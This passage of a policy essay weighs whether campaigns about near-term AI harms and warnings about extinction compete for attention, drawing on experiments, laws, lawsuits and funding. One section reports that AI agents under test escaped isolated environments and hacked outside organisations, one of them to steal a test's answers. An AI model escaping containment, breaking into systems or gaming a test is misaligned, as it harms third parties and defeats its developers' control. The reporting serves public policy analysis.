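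The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. These ratings should fall if the distraction claim is right.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p value |
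|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

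A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed by luck if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its p value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would pass that threshold by luck even if all were false. They adjusted the p values upwards to allow for this.

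Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The fall could be a real contrast effect, since losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same headlines seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely, so their overall concern may not have fallen.

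The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its p value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. But half of the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss immediate harms. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because each person saw five headlines once. People could also rate every harm as highly concerning. Front pages and parliamentary time are limited, so extinction could displace other harms there even if no reader became less worried about them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms and to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but they test the distraction claim mainly with ratings.

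People in the third experiment thought AI was less likely to cause existential harms than immediate ones. But when asked how significant the impact would be if each harm occurred, they rated the two kinds about equally. Existential harms would have far more victims, so the similar ratings suggest scope insensitivity, meaning that people responded only weakly to the number of victims. A ten-point scale exaggerates this effect, because someone who gives discrimination a 9 has only one point left for extinction.

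### Which messages people find most persuasive

The public relations case for talking about near-term harms relies heavily on a test that the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk, helped run in October 2025. In the test, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

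Respondents saw four of the messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling.

This method makes people choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one, because many people would call all 18 important. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

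The scores measure how compelling the messages are relative to each other. A person who would write to Congress after reading any of the four messages on the screen still has to choose one as the least compelling, and someone else might find all four useless and still choose a best one. If the existential risk message were slightly weaker than the rest, it would come last in both cases, and the scores would not show whether anybody would act.

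The researchers wanted to find out which messages would lead people to do things like sign petitions, but they did not count signatures. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but seldom connected this with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So job loss, the theme with the highest score, may not lead to much political action.

With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower a theme's average. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, for example, the mental health average would have risen to about zero. The researchers matched the messages for length, but they wrote the messages themselves and favour campaigns about near-term harms, so they could have written weaker messages about extinction without meaning to. The comparison would have been fairer if people who prefer to talk about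 extinction had written those three messages.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers several explanations for the poor result. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. This doesn't fit the results very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did better than messages about existential risk. Another is that people can't relate extinction by AI to anything they have experienced. This fits better, since people have seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima. The paper states that it has no direct experimental evidence for either explanation in the case of AI.

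People may also have disliked the extinction messages because they thought extinction was unlikely, which would be a sensible reason to be less interested in a petition about it. The test did not measure how likely people thought each harm was, so it can't separate disbelief from a lack of feeling. It also took place before the widespread worry about human survival that polls found in September 2026, so the order might be different now.

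Search data give some evidence about what people do outside surveys. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk. But they stayed far below the level that searches for "AI suicide" reached in August 2025, when news organisations were reporting the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose that month. A named victim seems to have attracted more attention than a statement about a risk to everyone. Search figures largely follow the news, though, so the difference may reflect what journalists chose to cover as much as what people cared about.

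### A public talk about extinction

A longer argument may change how people judge the risk of extinction more than a short message does. In March 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed the arguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. Afterward, Soares took questions from the audience.

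*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median overstates how much participants changed their minds. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study reports the midpoint of the range that contains the median. If the person in the middle moves from the first of those ranges to the second, the reported median rises by 20 points even if most people stay where they are. 61% did not change their answer, and the average estimate rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

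People who knew little about the subject changed the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who considered themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Both groups are small, but the pattern resembles the one in the science-funding experiment, and it would make sense if people were responding to arguments they had not heard before. Soares was trying to convince them that AI was dangerous, so the event is better evidence about the effect of new information than about the effect of psychological distance.

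The audience was self-selected and already thought the risk was high, so other people might find the same talk less convincing. The study had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the pressure to agree with a speaker after listening to him for an hour. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, which gave them an interest in the event having worked.

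Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. But the statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without ranking it above anything else. When estimating the probability, they also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 70% but expected governments to intervene might therefore have given a much lower figure without that assumption.

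## Laws, research and grants as evidence of priorities

Legislators, prosecutors and funders have to give something up when they choose a priority, unlike people who tell a pollster that AI worries them. Their choices are also recorded and dated. If named victims drive public action, officials should respond quickly when AI harms a particular child and slowly when nobody can point to a person it has harmed. Recent cases of both kinds allow a rough comparison.

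### The deaths of two teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it and campaigned for SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, testifying for it at several hearings. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, the announcement of the new law from Senator Steve Padilla's office, tells her son's story before it explains most of the rules.

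Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, about 20 months after Setzer's death. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind minors that they are talking to an AI, and keep sexual content away from them. Families can sue companies that break the rules.

Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, died in April 2025, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)* traces the bill to 30 January of that year, so his death can't have prompted it. His death may have helped the bill pass, since Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature after learning about Raine in August. But the Senate passed it 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1 in September, so it would probably have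 passed without the letter.

Supporters also had arguments that did not depend on one family. The original bill would have required companies to try to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes millions of consumers using chatbots as friends. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that New York had a chatbot law before California did.

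On 25 August 2025, the day before Raine's parents sued, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies to stop their chatbots from harming children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents as a main reason for the warning. The documents, which Reuters had revealed 11 days earlier, allowed Meta's chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight. The attorneys general also mentioned cases involving other chatbots, but much of their evidence was a company's written policy rather than the story of one child.

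On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, as the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced. The state used Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It also cited the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

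### AI agents that hacked other organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, and their letter summarises press reports to that date (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI had given an AI agent a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agent used a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

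Anthropic made a similar announcement on 30 July. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running tests of this kind until it could control them. They named a hacked company but no injured person. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, announced on 24 August in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Attorney General Steve Marshall said the incident showed that Americans' worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical".

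The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) both report that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the hacks. The hacks therefore did not prompt the investigation, though they may have influenced what the FTC asked for.

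The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether officials needed a named victim

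The table leaves out the FTC because its investigation came first.

| Event | Official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's governor signs SB 243, 13 October 2025 | About 20 months |
| Raine family's lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Florida sues OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | 279 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI, 3 August 2026 | 13 days |
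| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Alabama announces a subpoena, 24 August 2026 | 34 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI, partly over the hacks, 14 October 2026 | 85 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | European investigation, not yet open on 6 December 2026 | At least 138 days |

Officials evidently did not need a named person before acting. The table doesn't show that they act faster without one, because it compares letters, which take days to write, with laws, which take months to pass. The attorneys general sent their letters about equally quickly in both cases, 11 days after the report on Meta's documents and 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

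The states also sued much sooner after the hacks than Florida did after the Raine family's lawsuit, but they could use Florida's complaint as a model. They also had another reason to sue, because they had just seen how much a coordinated lawsuit against a technology company could win. In August 2026, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state that its platforms harmed children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

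The eight October lawsuits are hard to put in either category because they concern both harm to chatbot users and the danger from AI agents. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts, and six of them had signed the August letter about the hacks. Idaho listed "lost loved ones", cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in one sentence about the harm OpenAI had done.

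Arkansas asked a court to act on the larger danger, through measures that would do little for a teenager using today's ChatGPT. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI barred from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state also asked for a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values.

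Perhaps the states would not have sued over the agents alone, and needed the stories about children to make a persuasive case. But they also had a legal reason to include the chatbot claims. They sued under consumer protection laws, which cover companies that mislead their customers, and those laws fit a parent who believed ChatGPT was safe better than they fit a hacked AI company. The wording of a lawsuit is therefore poor evidence of what the plaintiffs care about most. Alabama had cited the same kind of law when it investigated the hacks by themselves, and in September a public interest group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach alone.

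The availability heuristic explains these events better than the identifiable victim effect. For years, people had to imagine an AI system escaping from its developers, but after July they could recall an example. Marshall's remark about fears that are no longer theoretical fits this explanation. But the hacks were also new evidence. They showed that two leading companies had failed to contain their own models and that one hadn't noticed, so even an unbiased regulator should have raised its estimate of the danger.

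Officials also responded in all of these cases. Many deaths and security breaches lead to no law or lawsuit, and a fair test of whether names matter would have to include those too.

### A California law about catastrophes

California has also legislated against disasters that have not happened yet. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This includes cases where a model evades the control of its developer or user.

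Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two weeks before the chatbot law, and both appear on a list of new laws from the Governor of California (2025). SB 53 had no equivalent of Megan Garcia, because nobody had died in the kind of catastrophe it addresses. So the same governor and legislature that approved a law with named victims also approved one without any.

Someone who thinks people neglect long-run AI risk could reply that SB 53 is weak. It mostly requires companies to disclose information, and a year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe and keep the ability to shut their models down. That veto would be decent evidence of neglect if Newsom had vetoed strong bills only when they lacked named victims.

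But he also signed a milder bill and vetoed a stronger one on chatbots. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the companies could rule out certain harms. He said AB 1064 was so broad that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. He had objected that SB 1047 singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. A governor who wants some regulation without driving away the state's largest industry would make the same four decisions, whoever the victims were.

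### The European Union's ban and its delay

In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act, the main European law on AI. From 2 December 2026, the amendment bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Those rules were due in August 2026, and most will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside products already covered by other safety laws will apply from August 2028.

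The identifiable victim effect predicts roughly this pattern. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself knows that she is a victim and can tell a journalist. Someone whose job application a biased system rejected will probably never find out, and the harm shows up only in statistics about thousands of applicants.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its official reasons were that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and that some member states had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a two-year pause that July. A ban on nudification apps needs no technical standards, and hardly any respectable company will defend these apps in public. These differences would have made the ban easier to pass even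 if legislators had cared equally about both groups of victims.

The amendment also doesn't fit the idea that governments put near-term harms first. The EU postponed protection against discrimination in hiring, a near-term AI harm, but the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Developers of the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control.

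Those powers help explain the slow European response to the hacks. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing when they escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. If the Commission never opens a formal investigation, the research exemption will explain that better than the lack of a named victim.

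### How much AI research is about safety

Researchers' choices of topic also show their priorities. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022. The annual number roughly quadrupled over those years, but AI safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. These figures mostly predate ChatGPT, released in late 2022, so they are a poor guide to the present share.

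The 2% also covers far more than long-run risk, and the share that concerns long-run risk depends on how papers are sorted. For example, interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A paper on it may help a bank find out why its model rejects certain borrowers, and may one day help a developer find out whether a model is deceiving its users, so it could count as near-term research, long-run research or both.

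In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers on AI safety and concluded that the field does a great deal of practical work on current systems. Their examples include interpretability and adversarial robustness (making AI hard to fool or manipulate). But many people who worry about extinction consider these topics essential to preventing it. They could accept every paper in the review and still describe much of this work as long-run research.

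Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety. In 300 of those, the authors say they want to prevent extinction or loss of control. Another 700 develop general methods, such as interpretability, without mentioning either. The remaining 1,000 deal with problems like bias and privacy in current systems.

| Rule for counting a paper as long-run research | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all AI papers |
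|---|---|---|---|
| The authors mention extinction or loss of control | 300 | 15% | 0.3% |
| The method could help prevent extinction or loss of control | 1,000 | 50% | 1% |

The same papers can therefore make long-run risk look like a small minority interest or half of the field. The count under the first rule can also change when the research does not. If reviewers dislike speculation about extinction, authors will leave it out of their introductions, and the count will fall. The second rule depends on who judges what "could help". The count would be more useful if researchers published both figures and had several people with different views on AI risk classify the same sample of papers.

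Counting papers also misses work that companies keep secret or publish only on their own websites, and it gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a project that took ten people two years.

Even with a perfect count, we would not know why researchers choose their topics. A PhD student can use existing data to test a hiring system for bias this year, but can't run an experiment on a superintelligent AI. Students need results to graduate, so they have good reason to prefer the first project, even if they think extinction is the more important problem. And if 98% of AI research is about something other than safety, long-run risk is neglected mostly in favor of research on making AI more capable or useful, and only a little in favor of research on near-term harms.

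### What funders support and why

Funders are freer to choose their priorities than students or prosecutors, and some explain their choices in public. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives money mainly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which resemble the factors in the benchmark for bias. Early in 2025, it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

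In 2017, Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million, citing the potential risks of advanced AI, when hardly anyone could have named a person harmed by such a system. This does not fit the theory that funders neglect dangers without visible victims. But Coefficient Giving is a very unusual funder, whose founders set out to compare causes using numbers, partly because they thought other donors relied too much on emotion. Its grants show that people can resist scope insensitivity when they try, but they are weak evidence of what most funders do.

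Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon. In October 2025, it committed $500 million over five years to give ordinary people more influence over how AI develops. Its five areas are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Most of these concern near-term harms, though security could include dangers that might become catastrophic.

The two budgets are not directly comparable. Humanity AI's commitment, which ten foundations made for five broad subjects over five years, averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving would spend $96 million a year if it kept up the pace of its 2025 call for proposals, but that figure extrapolates from a single round of grants on one subject. Adding Coefficient Giving's other AI grants, or leaving out the parts of Humanity AI that have little to do with safety, would make spending on long-run risk look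 much larger by comparison.

Government institutes follow instructions from ministers. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which is one of the best-known near-term harms. That July, the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control.

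None of the three cites a named victim as a reason for its choices. Even Humanity AI's stated beneficiaries are large groups such as workers and students. Stated reasons may leave out the real ones, since a foundation is unlikely to announce that it prefers causes with sympathetic individual victims.

### Why spending alone can't reveal a bias

Suppose two funders agree about everything, including that philanthropy as a whole should spend $60 million on long-run risk and $40 million on near-term harms. One has $60 million and spends all of it on long-run risk. The other has $40 million, sees that long-run risk already has enough money, and spends everything on near-term harms. The second funder acted on the same beliefs as the first, though anyone who saw only its accounts would conclude that it ignored extinction. A problem that others neglect deserves more of a funder's money, so we can't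 infer a funder's priorities from its budget without knowing what everyone else is spending.

An organisation's purpose also limits its choices. A foundation whose founder left money for education may not be allowed to spend it on preventing engineered pandemics. It can study AI tutors and cheating, and its trustees may do so while believing that extinction is a worse danger.

Poor tractability can also explain a low budget. A funder that worries about extinction may receive no proposals that would reduce the risk, perhaps because there are too few good researchers.

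Funders' preference for measurable results is harder to classify. Trustees like to know whether their money achieved anything. They can count how many workers found jobs after a retraining programme, but they have no similar count for a programme to prevent extinction. The preference is sensible when it helps a funder learn from its mistakes, but it can also lead a funder to neglect long-run risk as badly as psychological distance would, even if the danger doesn't feel distant to anyone.

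### Records that could show a bias

Written scores would be much more informative than totals. Before choosing among proposals, a funder could have its reviewers score each one on the three factors in the benchmark for bias and on how well it fits the funder's purpose. If proposals about near-term harms and proposals about long-run risk had the same scores and similar costs, but the funder accepted 40% of the near-term proposals and 20% of the long-run ones, something the scores don't measure would be affecting its decisions.

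The scores themselves could be biased. A reviewer to whom extinction feels unreal may give every project on it a low score for tractability, and the decisions would then look consistent. A funder could check for this by sending reviewers versions of one proposal with the same budget and work but different openings. For example, a plan to protect hospitals from cyberattacks could begin with a named patient who died during an attack, with the number of hospitals that criminals attack each year, or with AI agents that might attack hospitals in ten years. If reviewers scored the version with the named patient higher than the one with the statistics, but expected both to save the same number of lives, they would be responding to the name. The version about future agents describes a different danger, so reviewers would also have to state how likely they thought it was.

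Legislators seldom write down scores, but committees often publish an analysis of a bill's expected effects. Researchers could collect both failed and passed bills and look for cases where a death became public between two votes on the same text. If support rose while the committee's estimate of the harm stayed the same, the death probably affected the vote through sympathy, publicity or fear of the voters rather than by changing what legislators knew about the danger.

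## Whether campaigns about near-term harms misdirect safety effort

Messages about jobs and children may well win more support than messages about extinction, as the Seismic Foundation's test suggested. People who mainly fear extinction could still lose by using them. The argument goes like this:

1. Near-term framing wins more support than talk of extinction.
2. That support leads to measures against near-term harms.
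3. Those measures do little about long-run AI risk.
4. Attention, money and politicians' time are limited, so whatever goes to those measures can't go to others.
5. So near-term framing leaves less effort for long-run risk than an open campaign about extinction would.

The claim that campaigns about near-term harms misdirect safety effort is the reverse of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It applies only if one judges the campaigns by their effect on long-run risk. A law that prevents teenage suicides is worth having even if it does nothing about extinction, and someone who cares equally about both dangers has no reason to call it a waste.

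The premise that resources are limited is weaker than it looks, because although a legislature has only so many days in a session, campaigns can bring in new people and money. A parent who joins because of chatbots might never have joined a campaign about extinction, in which case the extinction campaign has lost nothing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives an example. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. Political funding for AI safety evidently grew, though the totals don't show which dangers the donors had in mind.

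### The case for starting with everyday harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* defends campaigns about near-term harms as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. When the public doesn't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens, and in American AI policy that favours the technology companies. Worries about jobs, children and mental health can add up to what the paper calls "policy demand", pressure from so many groups that politicians have to act. Their response may then extend well beyond the harm that first upset people.

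The paper gives the example of suicide linked to chatbots, which could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. All of these measures could later apply to catastrophic risks. The paper compares this with environmental policy, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate issues and eventually merged into one agenda.

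It admits that this may not happen. Campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities. Companies could also portray the whole subject as a moral panic. To avoid this, campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

The environmental comparison shows that separate worries can merge, but not how often they do. The paper also cites a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with changing policy since 1945. That count leaves out the groups that tried and failed, so it doesn't show how often such groups succeed.

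The paper's conclusion that mobilising people around everyday harms is necessary is more doubtful. California passed its law on catastrophic AI risks when hardly any voters ranked AI among their main concerns. Public pressure may be necessary for something stronger, such as the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed the year before, but that would not show that the pressure has to come from near-term harms. It could also come from worry about human survival, which most Americans were reporting to pollsters by September 2026.

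### A model of support and transfer

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on:

effort on long-run risk = support won × share of that support that reduces long-run risk

For a campaign about near-term harms, the second factor is its transfer. Suppose a campaign about extinction wins 100 units of support, and 80% of this ends up doing something about long-run risk. (The rest might go to symbolic resolutions or badly designed laws.) That makes 80 useful units. A campaign about jobs and children wins 250 units. It does better only if

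250 × transfer > 80, so transfer > 32%

If a third of the near-term campaign's support goes to measures that also reduce long-run risk, it produces slightly more useful units than the other campaign. If only a quarter does, it produces 62.5, which is fewer than the other campaign produces, despite being two and a half times as popular.

A near-term campaign might also reduce existing effort on long-run risk. Once a child safety law has passed, some people who would have backed strict rules for advanced AI may decide that the government has dealt with AI. Economists call this crowding out. If the near-term campaign reduces existing effort by 20 units, it has to produce 100 useful units to match the other campaign, so the threshold rises to 40%. The next table shows the threshold for other amounts of lost effort.

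| Support for the near-term campaign (extinction campaign = 100) | No crowding out | 20 units lost | 50 units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 64% | 80% | Impossible |
| 150 | 53% | 67% | 87% |
| 250 | 32% | 40% | 52% |
| 500 | 16% | 20% | 26% |

The campaign might instead add 20 units to existing effort, which would lower the threshold to 24%, if worry about chatbots makes people more willing to believe that AI companies are careless in general.

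Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and the Seismic Foundation's test can't show it because it didn't measure how many people would act on each message. The ratio has probably also changed since that test in October 2025. If extinction has become easier to raise, the near-term campaign has a smaller lead, and more transfer is needed to justify it.

### Whether small measures weaken support for large ones

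The best experiments on crowding out come from climate policy. Some critics of "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything, had argued that these cheap measures would weaken support for expensive ones that work better. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the economist Richard Thaler complained in 2017 that the only reference given for this view was an opinion article. Three researchers, including one of the article's two writers, then tested the claim in six experiments, published in 2019.

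The nudge in the main experiments would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The expensive policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. When they could only introduce the tax or do nothing, 70% chose the tax. When they could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, support for the tax fell to 55%, as some people chose the nudge alone.

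Deciding about the nudge first lowered support for the tax even among people who knew more about policy. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Of those who decided about the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who decided about the nudge first.

Across the comparisons involving the green nudge, the tax lost between about 12% and 42% of its supporters, though some of the smaller losses could have been due to chance. If existing support for rules on long-run AI risk is worth 100 units and a popular child safety law reduces it by the same proportions, the threshold for transfer in the main example would rise from 32% to between 37% and 49%.

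Those proportions may not apply to AI. The tax would have raised people's bills, so they had a reason to welcome a substitute. Most voters would not notice any cost from rules for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Legislators are more likely to behave like the people in the experiments, because they would lose the goodwill of a rich industry by passing strict rules but not by passing an age limit for chatbots. The experiments also used hypothetical decisions, whereas real laws take years, and new events during that time can revive support for a stronger policy.

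Another experiment is more relevant to AI than the overall average. The green nudge had reduced support for the carbon tax from 45% to 26%, but support stayed at 44% when the researchers offered a nudge about retirement savings alongside the tax instead. A small measure seems to reduce support for a large one only when people think both address the same problem.

This is a problem for the idea of policy demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* expects transfer because people see the harms of AI as connected, so anger about one leads to rules that cover others. But if voters see chatbots and extinction as parts of a single AI problem, a chatbot law can also persuade them that the problem is solved. If they see two separate problems, the law shouldn't reduce their concern about extinction or increase it much. Seeing the harms as connected therefore makes both transfer and crowding out more likely,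 and which effect is larger probably depends on what people hear when the first law passes.

In the last experiment, 60% of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax. Support rose to 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and to 73% when they explained instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Learning that the nudge would achieve little did not significantly reduce support for the nudge. This suggests that campaigners who want age limits could tell people plainly that the limits won't keep advanced AI under human control, and they might not lose any votes for the limits.

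### Transfer in law

No one appears to have measured how much of the effort behind AI laws transfers to long-run risk, but a law's requirements give some idea.

| Rule | Use against near-term harms | Use against long-run risk | Main limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals that a chatbot encouraged self-harm | Reveals that an AI agent escaped from a test | The definition of an incident may cover only injuries to users |
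| Independent testing | Checks how a model answers a suicidal teenager | Checks whether a model can evade shutdown | The tests themselves have little in common |
| Liability | Compensates families | Makes carelessness expensive while accidents are still small | Nobody can sue after extinction |
| Age checks | Keep children away from companion chatbots | Almost none | A model can be dangerous before it has any users |
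| Content bans | Stop apps that make fake nude images | Almost none, unless they cover help with weapons | They restrict what people make with AI, not what AI is able to do |

Independent testing for near-term harms transfers less directly to long-run risks. A tester who pretends to be an unhappy 14-year-old learns nothing about whether a model would copy itself to another company's servers. But the legal right to examine a model does carry over, as does an office with staff, computers and some experience of dealing with companies that lie. Very little carries over if the law grants that right only for products aimed at children.

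To transfer well, a rule also has to cover models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. The AI agents that hacked other organisations in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them, so a rule that applies when a company releases a product, or one that requires testing before release, would have come too late.

California's chatbot law is the obvious test case because a near-term harm inspired it. It contains parts of two of the four general measures in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, liability and transparency. Families can sue, and companies must publish their procedures for suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. But both parts apply only to companion chatbots, so the law looks more like the stalled campaign that the paper warns about than the beginning of broader rules, although it is only one law and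 later ones could build on it.

There is little sign of crowding out in California either. The legislature approved the chatbot law and the law on catastrophic risks in the same session, so one did not use up the time or goodwill needed for the other. Newsom signed the catastrophic-risk law first, so the chatbot law did not lead to it.

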